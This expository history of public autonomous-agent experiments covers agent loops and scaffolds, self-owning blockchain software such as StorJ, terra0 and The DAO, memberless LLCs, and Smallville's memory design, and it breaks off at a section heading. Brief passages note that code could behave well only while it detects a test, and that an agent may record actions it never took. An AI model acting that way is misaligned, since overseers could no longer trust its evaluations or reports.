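# From simulated agent towns to AI-run shops: a history of public experiments with autonomous agents

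## What an autonomous agent is and what these experiments have in common

An autonomous agent, in the sense that became common in 2023, is a computer program that uses a language model to choose its next action, carries the action out, takes in the result and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each answer, an agent can keep searching the web, sending messages, changing files or spending money for as long as its software lets it run. Since 2023 researchers, hobbyists, cryptocurrency developers and companies have run such programs for hours, days or months and let the public watch. The experiments include Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters; AutoGPT, a free program that would take on any goal a user typed in; agents that have their own cryptocurrencies; and agents that manage shops with paying customers.

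In each of these experiments, a language model runs inside ordinary software, works toward a goal that a person wrote, and operates for long stretches without a person choosing its next step.

The word "agent" is older than these experiments. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) cites the classic textbook definition, anything that can perceive its environment and act on it, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. In May 2025, at a developer conference held by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Willison complained that every speaker had used the word dozens of times without defining it. He settled for the definition that Anthropic's Hannah Moran eventually offered: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

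### Models, prompts and context windows

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a plausible continuation. Its developers set its behaviour beforehand by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, on a very large body of text. The parameters normally stay the same while people use the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes how a prompt becomes a response. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text.

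A language model retains nothing from one use to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, the interface to the Claude models is "stateless" by default, so the developer's program has to send the whole conversation again with every request. A chatbot can refer to a remark from ten minutes ago only because the program put the remark back into the prompt. The developer can also write replies that the model never gave and include them in the history as the model's own.

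The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both the prompt and the response. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for some older ones. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages. The models behind the first experiments of 2023 had much smaller windows. Even with a large window, accuracy and recall fall as it fills, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

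### One turn of the loop

A model only produces text, so a program has to turn some of that text into actions. It usually does this through tools. A tool is an operation that a programmer has prepared, such as looking up a stock figure or sending an email, along with a description of its purpose and the inputs it needs. The model receives only the description and, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "never runs anything on its own." When the model's response contains a request in the agreed format, the program runs the operation and adds the result to the next prompt.

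Suppose an agent has to keep a shelf of drinks stocked in an office shop. One morning its program assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions (keep the shelf full, spend no more than $100 a week), descriptions of four tools (check the storeroom, message a worker, order from a wholesaler, write a note), and any notes from earlier days. The prompt also includes the news that customers bought 20 cans of cola yesterday and 4 are left.

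The model returns a short structured request to use the storeroom tool with "cola" as the input. Nothing has happened in the shop yet. The program reads the request, runs the stock query and gets the answer 30. It adds the request and the answer to the end of the history, and the longer history becomes the next prompt. On the second pass, the model returns a request to message a worker, asking for 20 cans to go on the shelf. The program sends the message and records that it did so. On the third pass, the model returns an ordinary sentence saying that restocking is under way. Because the sentence contains no tool request, the program stops.

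This repeated cycle of observing, deciding, acting and recording the result is the agent loop. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of the field, traces its standard form to ReAct, in which the model writes a thought and then an action, receives an observation, and starts again. The code can be very short. But the history may not match what is on the shelf. If the model returns the sentence "I have restocked the cola" without a tool request, the sentence goes into the history and the shelf stays as it was. If the worker never reads the message, the history still shows that the program sent it. Unless some tool checks the shelf, the model has no other evidence.

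A coding assistant hands control back to its user when the loop stops. An experiment that runs for weeks needs something to restart the loop, perhaps a timer or a customer's message. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated vending-machine business from the testing company Andon Labs, used an artificial clock. Each tool call moved the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and another tool skipped to the next day. Every morning the program listed the sales and any new email. If the model returned text without a tool request, an automatic message reminded it to keep going.

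An agent differs from older automation in that the model is free to choose the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow paths a programmer fixed in the code, from agents, in which the model directs the process. A restocking workflow would, every day, check the storeroom and then message the worker. An agent might instead order lemonade, or write a note and do nothing else. This freedom is a matter of degree, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. A shop owner who insists on approving every order over $50 slightly reduces the agent's autonomy.

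Verbs like "choose" and "plan" are shorthand. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

### Memory and the scaffold

The scaffold is all the software around the model: prompts, memory, tools, schedules and checks. The field has not agreed on the term. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the additional tools, memory and services, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "harness" throughout. The broad sense of "scaffold" is more useful for comparing experiments because it leaves only two things to compare, the model and everything else.

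The scaffold matters most for memory. Every pass of the loop adds text, and the program must send all of it again on the next pass. If each step adds k tokens, the nth request carries about nk tokens, and the total over n requests is k × n(n + 1)/2. An agent that takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each ends with a prompt of 50,000 tokens and has sent about 2.5 million in total. Providers save computation by reusing their earlier work on the repeated text, as Bolin explains, but the prompt still grows until it fills the context window. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls to complete a single user request.

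The crudest remedy is to drop the oldest text. In most of the *Vending-Bench* runs, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of the history. Another is compaction, in which the program replaces a long history with a short summary. Both methods lose information. If the cola wholesaler writes in March that prices will rise in June, that email may have been dropped or left out of the summary by June, and the model will then set its prices without taking the increase into account. An agent also loses its history whenever a programmer starts it afresh. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers on long projects, where each new session "begins with no memory of what came before."

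So the scaffold has to store information outside the prompt and bring it back at the right moment. Backlund and Petersson gave their agent a scratchpad for free text, a store in which each item has a label, and a vector database. The vector database turns every saved text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the entries whose lists point in nearly the same direction as the list for the current query. A search for "cola cost" can therefore turn up an email about soft-drink prices. Smallville had the same problem two years earlier. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Generative Agents* that they built a memory system because the characters' past experience could not fit into the window of the models they had.

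An agent's conduct is therefore never evidence about the model alone. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes an agent at time t by the model's parameters θ<sub>t</sub> and the scaffold Σ<sub>t</sub>, which together determine what the agent does. The same model may behave quite differently with a different scaffold. The right scaffold also changes with the model, since designers build in assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself. For example, Anthropic's engineers added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its tasks too early as its context window filled. They warn that such assumptions go stale as models improve.

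### Sandboxes and open settings

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent's actions affect nothing outside it. The game world Smallville was one. *Vending-Bench* was another, though it looked more like ordinary business. The agent wrote to wholesalers, but a language model wrote their replies, and customers' purchases were calculated from a formula for how demand responds to price. An open setting contains real people, platforms or money that the experimenters do not control.

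Many experiments fall between the two. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees were the customers and messaged the agent on Slack, and the agent could change prices at the real checkout. Its email tool, however, could not send real mail. Andon Labs received the messages and played the wholesaler without telling the model. A real and a simulated email tool look the same to the model, because it receives only a description of the tool and the results the tool returns.

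So it is more accurate to draw the boundary around each tool than around the whole agent. Programmers' sandboxes work that way too. The sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent restricts which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network, but Bolin points out that it covers only the agent's built-in tool for running commands. Tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Blockchains, wallets, tokens and smart contracts

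Several of the experiments gave their agents cryptocurrency, which needs four more terms. The definitions below follow NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, copied across many computers, that needs no central body to keep it. As long as the network works as intended, nobody can alter a past entry without being detected. A wallet is software or a device that stores private keys, the secret codes an owner uses to sign transactions. A token is a digital representation of value or rights on the blockchain, unrelated to the tokens a language model processes. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that runs when a transaction triggers it and updates the record according to preset rules. For example, it can hold funds and pay them out when someone meets its conditions.

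Whoever controls the keys to tokens controls the tokens. Owners can keep their keys in their own wallets or leave them with a third party (Lesavre, Varin and Yaga, *Blockchain Networks*, 2021). Because a key is a piece of data, a program can hold one too, and an agent whose scaffold has access to a key can make payments without asking a bank. Often it matters more whether the people who run the scaffold can also use that key.

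### Four questions to put to each experiment

Someone wrote each agent's goal, and the exact wording matters because an agent that does something alarming may be following its instructions to the letter. Goals also differ in whether anyone can tell when the agent has reached them. The *Vending-Bench* agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for its machine and had to make money. A goal like "Improve the world" gives no clear point at which the agent has succeeded.

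A description of an agent's scaffold covers its memory, tools, schedule and approvals. It should also cover the people who helped run it, because leaving them out makes the agent look more independent than it was. In the office shop, Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge by hand when the agent requested it. In other experiments, a person may restart a stalled program or choose which of its drafts the public sees.

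Describing what an agent could affect means listing its tools and noting what real or simulated system each one was connected to. An agent that writes about buying a building but has no tool for making a payment has only produced text.

The experiments differ in how they measured success and how much evidence they published. Backlund and Petersson's main score was net worth at the end of a run, counting cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. They ran each model five times. They compared the models with only one person, who worked at the task for five hours, but they reported this, so readers can allow for it. Many public experiments have no score and offer only a selection of striking messages from the agent, which are weak evidence of what it did. The record of tool calls and their results is better evidence, and where the experimenters have not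 published it, the public has to rely on the word of people who may be selling the model or the token.

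## Self-owning software on blockchains, 2011–2022

Years before anyone put a language model in charge of a shop, programmers were designing software that would keep its own earnings and have no human owner. They also called these programs autonomous agents, though "self-owning agents" is a clearer name. Most of the designs followed fixed rules and used no language model.

Software that merely spends money was already common. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, notes that automated trading programs move very large sums, but through accounts registered to people or companies, so nobody thinks of the programs as rich. Bitcoin, the blockchain currency that began running in 2009, seemed to change this because a wallet requires only a private key, and no bank has to identify the owner.

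### Programs that pay their own rent

The idea of self-owning software is older than Bitcoin. In January 1998 the cryptographer Adam Back posted *autonomous agents* to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who hoped to protect privacy through cryptography. He described a market in which programs would buy processor time, bandwidth and disk space, and could send their profits to their creators or spend them on spreading further. He also warned that a program might fund itself by breaking into other people's machines. In Daniel Suarez's 2006 novel *Daemon*, as Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* recounts, a program keeps running after its creator dies and in effect owns itself, because it controls his money through shell companies.

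The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* page traces the Bitcoin version to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, answered with *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011), a worked design for a file-sharing site that would run without staff. A customer sends enough bitcoin to cover 24 hours of storage and one download, then uploads a file. Each further day and each byte transferred reduces the balance. When the balance falls below zero, downloads stop, and if it stays there too long, the program deletes the file. The program uses its surplus to rent a second server and start a copy of itself there.

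Maxwell conceded that the program would not be clever enough to find new hosting companies by itself, so he had it buy the knowledge:

1. The program advertises for a script that can install it on a new host. Whoever offers one must also put up the full cost of starting the copy, and something more.
2. The program starts the copy cheaply, tests it, and sends it some customers, at first relaying their traffic so that it can check the service.
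3. The copy pays the original a share of its profits. If it stops paying, or customers complain, the original shuts it down and keeps the money.
4. If the copy does well, the original repays the investor with interest and hands the copy control of its own funds.

A bad script therefore costs its author money, and the program never has to evaluate whether a proposal is sound. Maxwell was less confident about accepting new application code. The program could test the code in a simulation first, but code that can detect the simulation may behave well only during the test.

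In an August 2013 talk, Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who also worked on Bitcoin, gave the idea its best-known form, a thought experiment about a driverless taxi that owns itself. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, Hearn explained how it would work. A passenger's phone would post a destination on an online marketplace called Tradenet, and nearby taxis would send back prices based on their distance and fuel. The passenger or the phone would then choose a taxi by price, comfort and record of completed rides. The car would use the fare to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs. Its rules would let it save a little money "but not excessive amounts", so fares would stay low.

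The car also hires human programmers to improve its software, then runs the new version on half its rides to see whether it earns more than the old one. Cars with spare money jointly order another from the factory, and the new car pays them part of its profits until it has repaid what Hearn called a "birth loan". If a city has too many taxis, some drive elsewhere or switch themselves off for a while. A car that cannot pay for fuel goes bankrupt and is salvaged.

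David Bailey, who studies the car industry at Aston Business School, told the BBC that he could not see self-owning cars happening, since large fleets buy and build more cheaply and would undercut a car that owns only itself. Hearn largely agreed. He expected companies like Google and Uber to dominate, and called the self-owning car almost a reaction against that trend. Bailey's objection applies to any self-owning business, because the profit it saves by having no owner has to outweigh everything a larger competitor gains from size.

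### Who owns the computer?

Factories had replaced manual workers with machines but kept their managers. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013), Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, asked whether a company could instead replace its managers with code that carries out its mission, collects revenue and pays people to do specialised tasks.

But code runs on somebody's computer, and that person can switch it off or edit it to send all the money to himself. Buterin's solution was to spread the program over many computers so that no single owner has the key. The mathematics comes from Shamir's Secret Sharing. In an example with invented numbers, the secret is 7, and three people each receive one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say y = 7 + 3x. Their points are (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw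 the line and find the 7, but one person alone learns nothing about it, since lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use curves that need more points, so that, for instance, any 501 of 1,000 computers can recover a key and any 500 cannot.

But recovering the key would expose it, so Buterin added secure multiparty computation, in which the computers do arithmetic on their separate shares and together produce a valid signature without anyone seeing the key. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of computers, so ten computers need about 1,000 steps and a thousand need about a billion. A billion steps of a simple loop took Buterin's laptop about 20 seconds. He concluded that only the core of such a company should run this way and that outside contractors should do the harder thinking.

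That left a trade-off that later experiments with language models also faced. Rules simple enough to run on thousands of computers whose owners don't trust each other can't do much, while a program able to run a varied business generally needs an ordinary server, whose operator can interfere.

### Agents, DAOs and the place of people

By the spring of 2014 enthusiasts were using half a dozen overlapping names for these projects, and Buterin (2014) tried to sort them out in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*. An autonomous agent, as he defines it, needs no particular person to be involved, or even to know that it exists. Computer viruses were an existing example. A more useful one would be a cloud-computing service that uses its profits to rent more servers, much like Maxwell's site. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, also makes its own decisions but depends on hiring people to do what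 it cannot, an arrangement Buterin called "automation at the center, humans at the edges".

He laid the possibilities out on a grid, according to who decides and who does the work:

| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Ordinary organizations, and decentralized organizations whose members vote through a blockchain | Robots, as on a factory line |
| **Software decides** | DAOs | Fully autonomous agents |

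Buterin also required a DAO to have internal capital, meaning property of its own that it can use to reward people. Maxwell's site would sit near the border between the two lower boxes, because it runs on its own but buys scripts from people. Hearn's taxi would sit there too.

The line between a DAO and a decentralized organization run by its members is harder to draw, because people who control all of a program's inputs in effect control its decisions. Buterin distinguished the two by how people regard a majority that bands together to steer the outcome, which is an attack in a DAO but ordinary voting in a members' organization. When he applied this test to Bitcoin, it did not fit neatly. In 2013 two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed about whether a block of transactions was valid, and the record split in two. The operators of the largest groups of computers met in an online chat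 and agreed to back one branch, which overtook the other six hours later. Users accepted this as legitimate, but Buterin still classed Bitcoin as a DAO, though an imperfectly autonomous one.

The distinction was lost in common use. Hassan and De Filippi (2021), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, found that most definitions describe people coordinating through rules that a blockchain enforces. They quote Buterin's own Ethereum white paper, in which a DAO's members may spend its money and change its code. Most of what people now call DAOs would therefore fall in the upper left box of the 2014 grid.

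### terra0, the forest that buys itself

terra0 is an art project that began at the University of the Arts in Berlin. Its white paper of May 2016, by Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, in *terra0*, is the most fully worked plan of the period for a thing that comes to own itself, in this case a piece of woodland.

The initiators buy the land and sign it over to the forest, which a smart contract represents. In exchange they receive terra0 tokens, a form of debt that the contract repays by buying the tokens back when it can. In the more detailed version, the initiators first sell these tokens to the public to raise the purchase price, so the forest also starts out in debt to the people who bought them.

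The forest then begins selling its timber. Every six months, a program on an ordinary server fetches satellite pictures of the land and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees. A smart contract cannot fetch data from the internet itself, so a service called an oracle copies the result onto the blockchain. The contract calculates how many cubic metres can be felled without shrinking the stock of trees and offers that amount as "Woodtokens", each a licence to fell and remove an agreed quantity of timber. Buyers pay in ether, Ethereum's currency, and fell the trees themselves. The contract uses the income to buy back terra0 tokens. Once nobody else holds any, the forest is its own sole shareholder.

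In Seidler and colleagues' simplified budget, spruce forest costs about €1 per square metre, or €10,000 per hectare. A hectare yields up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year, which sells at €30 per cubic metre, so it earns up to €300 a year and at that rate repays its debt in about 33 years. After that the forest can save for more land. If prices never changed and there were no other costs, the second hectare would take another 33 years, the third about 17 more and the fourth about 11, because each added hectare brings in another €300 a year. The forest would reach four hectares after some 94 years.

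That budget leaves out interest. If the token holders asked for 2% a year (an invented rate), repayment would take about 55 years. At 3%, the €300 interest on €10,000 would take up all the income, and the debt would never shrink. Server fees and the oracle would leave even less for repayment. Seidler and colleagues note that they also left out the growing value of ageing trees, which would help. On these figures, the forest can buy itself only if its backers lend at almost no interest, which is plausible for an artwork and much less so for a business.

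The idea that a thing could become its own owner by buying itself predates terra0. Bayern credits the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen with imagining, in 1986, a corporation that buys back all its own shares and so becomes "ownerless". terra0 added a program to carry out the purchase. In the white paper, Seidler and colleagues acknowledged that little of the project would be autonomous at first. They listed seven criteria for an autonomous agent, including paying for itself, adapting and making copies. The simplest version, the only one they specified in detail, met three, and the initiators would still have to adjust the program by hand.

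### What people actually built

terra0's founders went on to make smaller works. Denny, in *Terra0 on Economies Beyond the Human*, a podcast episode with two of them, mentions flowers sold as tokens and a bonsai tree with its own cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet allows money to arrive in the name of a tree, but someone still has to write the rules for spending it.

The largest example built was an investment fund called The DAO. Anyone could buy its tokens with ether, and token holders would vote on which projects to finance. Its appeal was that code would hold the money, so no manager could steal it. According to a note on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, the fund sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million when the sale closed in May 2016. Hassan and De Filippi put the number of investors at 11,000.

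An attacker took about $50 million, a third of the total, before the fund had financed a single project (JD Supra, 2017). The contract ran exactly as published, but its code had a flaw. It sent ether to a withdrawing investor before reducing the investor's recorded balance. A recipient that was itself a program could respond to the payment by requesting another withdrawal, and the contract would pay again because the recorded balance had not yet changed.

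The Ethereum community recovered the money by adopting a changed version of the blockchain, a "fork", from which investors could withdraw their ether. Most users accepted the fork, which by Buterin's 2014 test was a majority steering the outcome. A large enough group could therefore control funds that no single person could. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did not treat The DAO as ownerless either, and investigated it together with Slock.it, the German company behind it, and Slock.it's co-founders.

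Two art projects lasted longer by giving people more to do. Primavera De Filippi, the co-author of the DAO definition above, makes Plantoids, metal flowers that accept cryptocurrency from viewers. When a Plantoid's wallet holds enough, its smart contract pays an artist to make another, and contributors help to choose the design. This comes close to Buterin's formula, although the contributors make the important choice of design. Botto, which the German artist Mario Klingemann and his collaborators launched in 2021, produces pictures with image-generating models, and holders of its token vote on which one goes to auction. Its models make the images and people decide, which is the opposite of what Buterin meant by a DAO. Botto was also an early pairing of an AI system with a tradable token, a combination that many agent developers used in 2024 and 2025.

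### Can software own anything?

A smart contract can hold ether because the blockchain determines ownership solely by keys and rules. Whether a contract can own a forest depends on a state's courts and registries, and the terra0 white paper is weakest on this point. Seidler and colleagues argue that blockchains let "non-human actors" administer capital and therefore claim a right to property. They cite the Whanganui River in New Zealand and the rights of nature in Ecuador's 2008 constitution, but in both cases state law conferred the status, which controlling money does not do. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) states the orthodox position that an algorithm is property, so it can neither own things nor bind people to carry out its decisions. Only a legal entity, such as a person or a company, can do that.

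Bayern replies that software does not need to be a legal person if it can control one. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program determines. The founder then transfers the relevant property to the company and resigns as its only member. The company still exists and can own land, sign contracts and go to court, but it has no members left to overrule the program.

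The obvious obstacle is that a model statute adopted by several US states dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern noticed that the 90-day rule is missing from the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change, so the founder can apparently override it in the agreement. Only one state would need to allow this, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

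Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objected that no court would let a memberless company carry on indefinitely, whatever the wording. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replied partly that the one-person company also began as something of a loophole and is now routine. He also offered a method that avoids the disputed reading. The founder creates two LLCs controlled by the same program, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company now has exactly one member, as the statute seems to require, but no human is in charge. In a shorter piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asked how much a memberless company differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously.

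LoPucki is the more useful critic because he accepts so much of this argument. He doubts that LLCs can last without members but thinks the Oak and Pine arrangement works, and is alarmed that it does. He argues that companies without human controllers would do best at crime, because a program cannot be imprisoned and does not fear punishment. A company would give the program an identity to trade behind, and most US states did not ask who controlled the companies they registered. If one state tightened its rules, the company could move to another, and states that earn money from registrations have little reason to tighten them. The two therefore agree that the law already allows at least one method, but disagree about whether anyone should want it.

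Bayern partly answers the liability problem. The designer of a dangerous system could still be liable for negligence, and a court could seize the program's keys. A company also gives victims something to sue, unlike a program running on the internet without one. Bayern suggests retaining a lawyer from the start with power only to defend lawsuits, because a company that fails to respond loses by default. This helps with accidents but does little about LoPucki's criminal company, whose founder would be unlikely to choose a visible address and a diligent lawyer. Hassan and De Filippi describe a further doubt, that legal personhood is commonly understood to require identified people who answer for the entity's actions, and a truly autonomous organization has no such people.

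The other standing objection is that people still maintain the software. Paying for maintenance is not much of a problem, since human companies also buy repairs and legal advice, and Bayern treats the person who fills a vending machine as one more input, like disk space. Control is a harder problem, because LoPucki counts a company as algorithmic only if its creator can no longer modify the algorithm. terra0's simplest version fails that test because its initiators must keep adjusting it. But if they walked away, the forest would be stuck with the rules of 2016 when timber prices, file formats or the satellite supplier changed. LoPucki similarly argues that a simple vending business might run for years, but only until circumstances changed. It was hard to make a program with fixed rules both independent and adaptable.

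Language models weakened that constraint, because a model can respond to situations that no programmer foresaw, but they did not settle who owns the result. That question arose again with the leases for the AI-run shops of 2026, and legislators have begun to address it. The Ohio Legislature's *H.B. 469*, as introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from managing companies or owning any property, and would assign whatever an AI system appeared to own to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

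## Smallville, 2023: how a town of 25 simulated people worked

Game designers had run into the same limit as the designers of self-owning software. A character that follows fixed rules does only what its programmer wrote down, and no programmer can write down everything a townsperson might do in a day. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, graduate student Joon Sung Park recalls that researchers had given up on convincingly humanlike characters about ten years earlier because the problem was too hard. He thought language models made it worth another try.

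In April 2023, Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google released a paper about Smallville, a town drawn in the style of the computer game The Sims. The town had a café, a bar, a park, a college, houses, shops and 25 inhabitants. The team used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to generate the inhabitants' words and actions because programmers could use GPT-4 only by invitation. The team put a demonstration of one simulation on a public website and published the code.

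A footnote in the paper explains that phrases about agents doing things or going places are shorthand. The agents' behaviour, like that of animated Disney characters, is meant to be believable but does "not imply genuine agency". A sentence like "Isabella invited Maria" is shorthand in the same way.

### Identities as seed memories

Each character began as one paragraph of English. John Lin's paragraph gives his job (he keeps the pharmacy counter at the market), his family (his wife Mei teaches at the college and his son Eddy studies music) and his opinions of the neighbours. He thinks Sam Moore is kind, and he knows of two other neighbours but has never met them. The researchers separated these statements with semicolons. Before the first morning, the scaffold split the paragraph at each semicolon and saved every piece as a memory.

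A character's identity was therefore mostly a handful of entries in a growing list. From time to time the scaffold searched the list for the character's core traits, current occupation and feelings about recent progress, and had the model condense the results into a short description. The scaffold reused that description in many later prompts. The original paragraph influenced the character only as far as its pieces still turned up in the search.

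### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Each character's memory stream is a log in plain English of everything the character perceived, planned or concluded. Each entry holds a description and the times the scaffold created and last retrieved the entry. Most entries are routine observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

The whole memory stream would not fit into the context window, and Park and colleagues found that replacing it with a summary worked poorly. When they asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, what she was passionate about, the model used a summary of all her experiences and wrote vaguely about collaborations and cleanliness. It gave a more specific answer from a few well-chosen memories, describing how she liked making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

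The scaffold chooses memories by scoring every entry on recency, importance and relevance. Recency is 0.995<sup>h</sup>, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the entry. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the scaffold stores the entry. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of 1 and a break-up as an example of 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how closely the entry matches the current situation. The scaffold turns both texts into lists of numbers, as in a vector database, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

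The three parts run on different scales, so the scaffold rescales each one. It subtracts the lowest value among the memories and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so that every part runs from 0 to 1. Then it adds them:

score = α<sub>1</sub> × recency + α<sub>2</sub> × importance + α<sub>3</sub> × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Suppose someone asks Isabella about her plans for Valentine's Day, and her stream holds only three memories, all invented for this example. She wiped the counter an hour ago, asked Maria twenty hours ago to help decorate the café, and learned forty hours ago that a close friend was moving away.

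| Memory | Recency, raw and scaled | Importance, raw and scaled | Relevance, raw and scaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped the counter | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Asked Maria to help decorate | 0.905 → 0.49 | 6 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.06 |
| Friend is moving away | 0.818 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.17 |

The decorating memory ranks first, and if the prompt has room for only two entries, the memory about the counter is left out. Without the rescaling, importance would far outweigh the other factors, and the friend's move would rank first with 10.1, against 7.7 for the decorations.

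Rescaling also gives recency more influence than the decay factor suggests. At 0.995 an hour, a memory takes almost six days to lose half its recency, and if it isn't retrieved during the full two days of the simulation, it still scores 0.79. Rescaling that narrow range to run from 0 to 1 widens the differences, so yesterday's events score much lower than today's. Retrieving a memory resets its clock, so memories that are retrieved often remain easy to retrieve.

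### Reflection

Observations alone led to shallow answers. The researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with. The model picked Wolfgang, who lived in the same dorm and appeared in the most entries, even though the two had only ever passed each other.

Park and colleagues added a second type of memory, the reflection. The scaffold keeps a running total of the importance of recent events and starts the reflection process when the total passes 150. Fifty-one events with an importance of 3 would be enough, as would nineteen with an importance of 8. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day.

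The scaffold gives the model the latest 100 entries in an agent's memory stream and asks for the three most salient questions it could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It uses each question as a search query and collects the memories with the highest scores. The model then has to draw five insights from these memories and cite the numbered entries behind each one. One insight, based on four entries, was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The scaffold saves each insight in the memory stream with pointers to its sources.

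Reflections can draw on earlier reflections, forming a tree with observations at the bottom and more abstract statements above. With reflections in his stream, Klaus chose Maria Lopez, another student absorbed in her research.

The pointers let a researcher trace a conclusion back to the events it came from, but the conclusion can still be wrong. Once a mistaken conclusion is in the stream, the scaffold can retrieve it like any other memory.

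### Plans, and the man who ate lunch three times

If the scaffold's prompt contained only a description of Klaus, the time and the question of what he should do now, he ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. Each answer was reasonable for a student at that hour, but the sequence was absurd.

The remedy was to plan each day in advance. Each morning the scaffold gives the model the character's description and a summary of the previous day, and the model writes a list of five to eight broad items. Eddy Lin's list had him going to classes at 10:00, working on his composition from 1:00 to 5:00, having dinner at 5:30 and going to bed by 11:00. The scaffold then has the model divide the items into hours, and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's four o'clock break became a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and some tidying at 4:50. The scaffold fills in this detail only for the near future,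 since the character may change plans before the evening.

Plans go into the memory stream too, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. With a plan, Klaus ate at Hobbs Cafe at noon, went to the library at 1:00 and took a walk at 3:00.

To let characters depart from their plans and socialize, the scaffold also prompts the model at every step to decide whether a character should react to what it has just perceived. In one example, John Lin comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The scaffold searches John's memories for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing, finds that Eddy likes to walk when he is thinking about music, and puts a summary in the prompt. The model suggests that John ask Eddy about his composition. The scaffold then rewrites John's plan from that point and starts a conversation.

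The system generates the conversation one line at a time. Each prompt contains the speaker's memories of the other person and the conversation so far, and the exchange continues until the model has one speaker end it. Each agent's memory stream then holds a record of the conversation, so news could spread through Smallville without any code written for that purpose.

### From a sentence to a move on the map

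The model produces sentences but the game needs coordinates, so Park and colleagues stored the town as a tree in which places contain smaller places and finally objects. For example, a house contains a kitchen, which contains a stove. Each character has its own copy of the parts it has seen, starting with its home, workplace and usual shops. This copy can go out of date while the character is elsewhere, and the scaffold corrects it when the character returns.

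To send Eddy on his short walk, the scaffold turns his copy of the tree into English, listing the rooms of the house he is in and the other areas he knows. It then prompts the model to choose where he should go, with an instruction to stay in the current area if the activity can happen there. The model chooses the Lin family's house. The scaffold prompts it again to choose a part of the house, gets the garden, and continues until it reaches the end of a branch. A path-finding program of the kind games have used for decades then walks the figure there.

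Objects change in a similar way. When Isabella makes espresso for a customer, the scaffold prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state and changes it from "off" to "brewing coffee". A server records every position and state, then sends each character what is within its field of view. These perceptions enter the character's memory stream, and the loop repeats. Viewers saw small figures with emoji over their heads representing their actions, and could click on a figure to read the full sentence describing its action.

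Users could also change what happened in the town. If a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she would turn it off and make a new breakfast. Users could walk around as visitors, or speak to a character as its "inner voice", which made the model more likely to treat the words as an order. John Lin entered the race for mayor after his inner voice told him to.

### The two-day run

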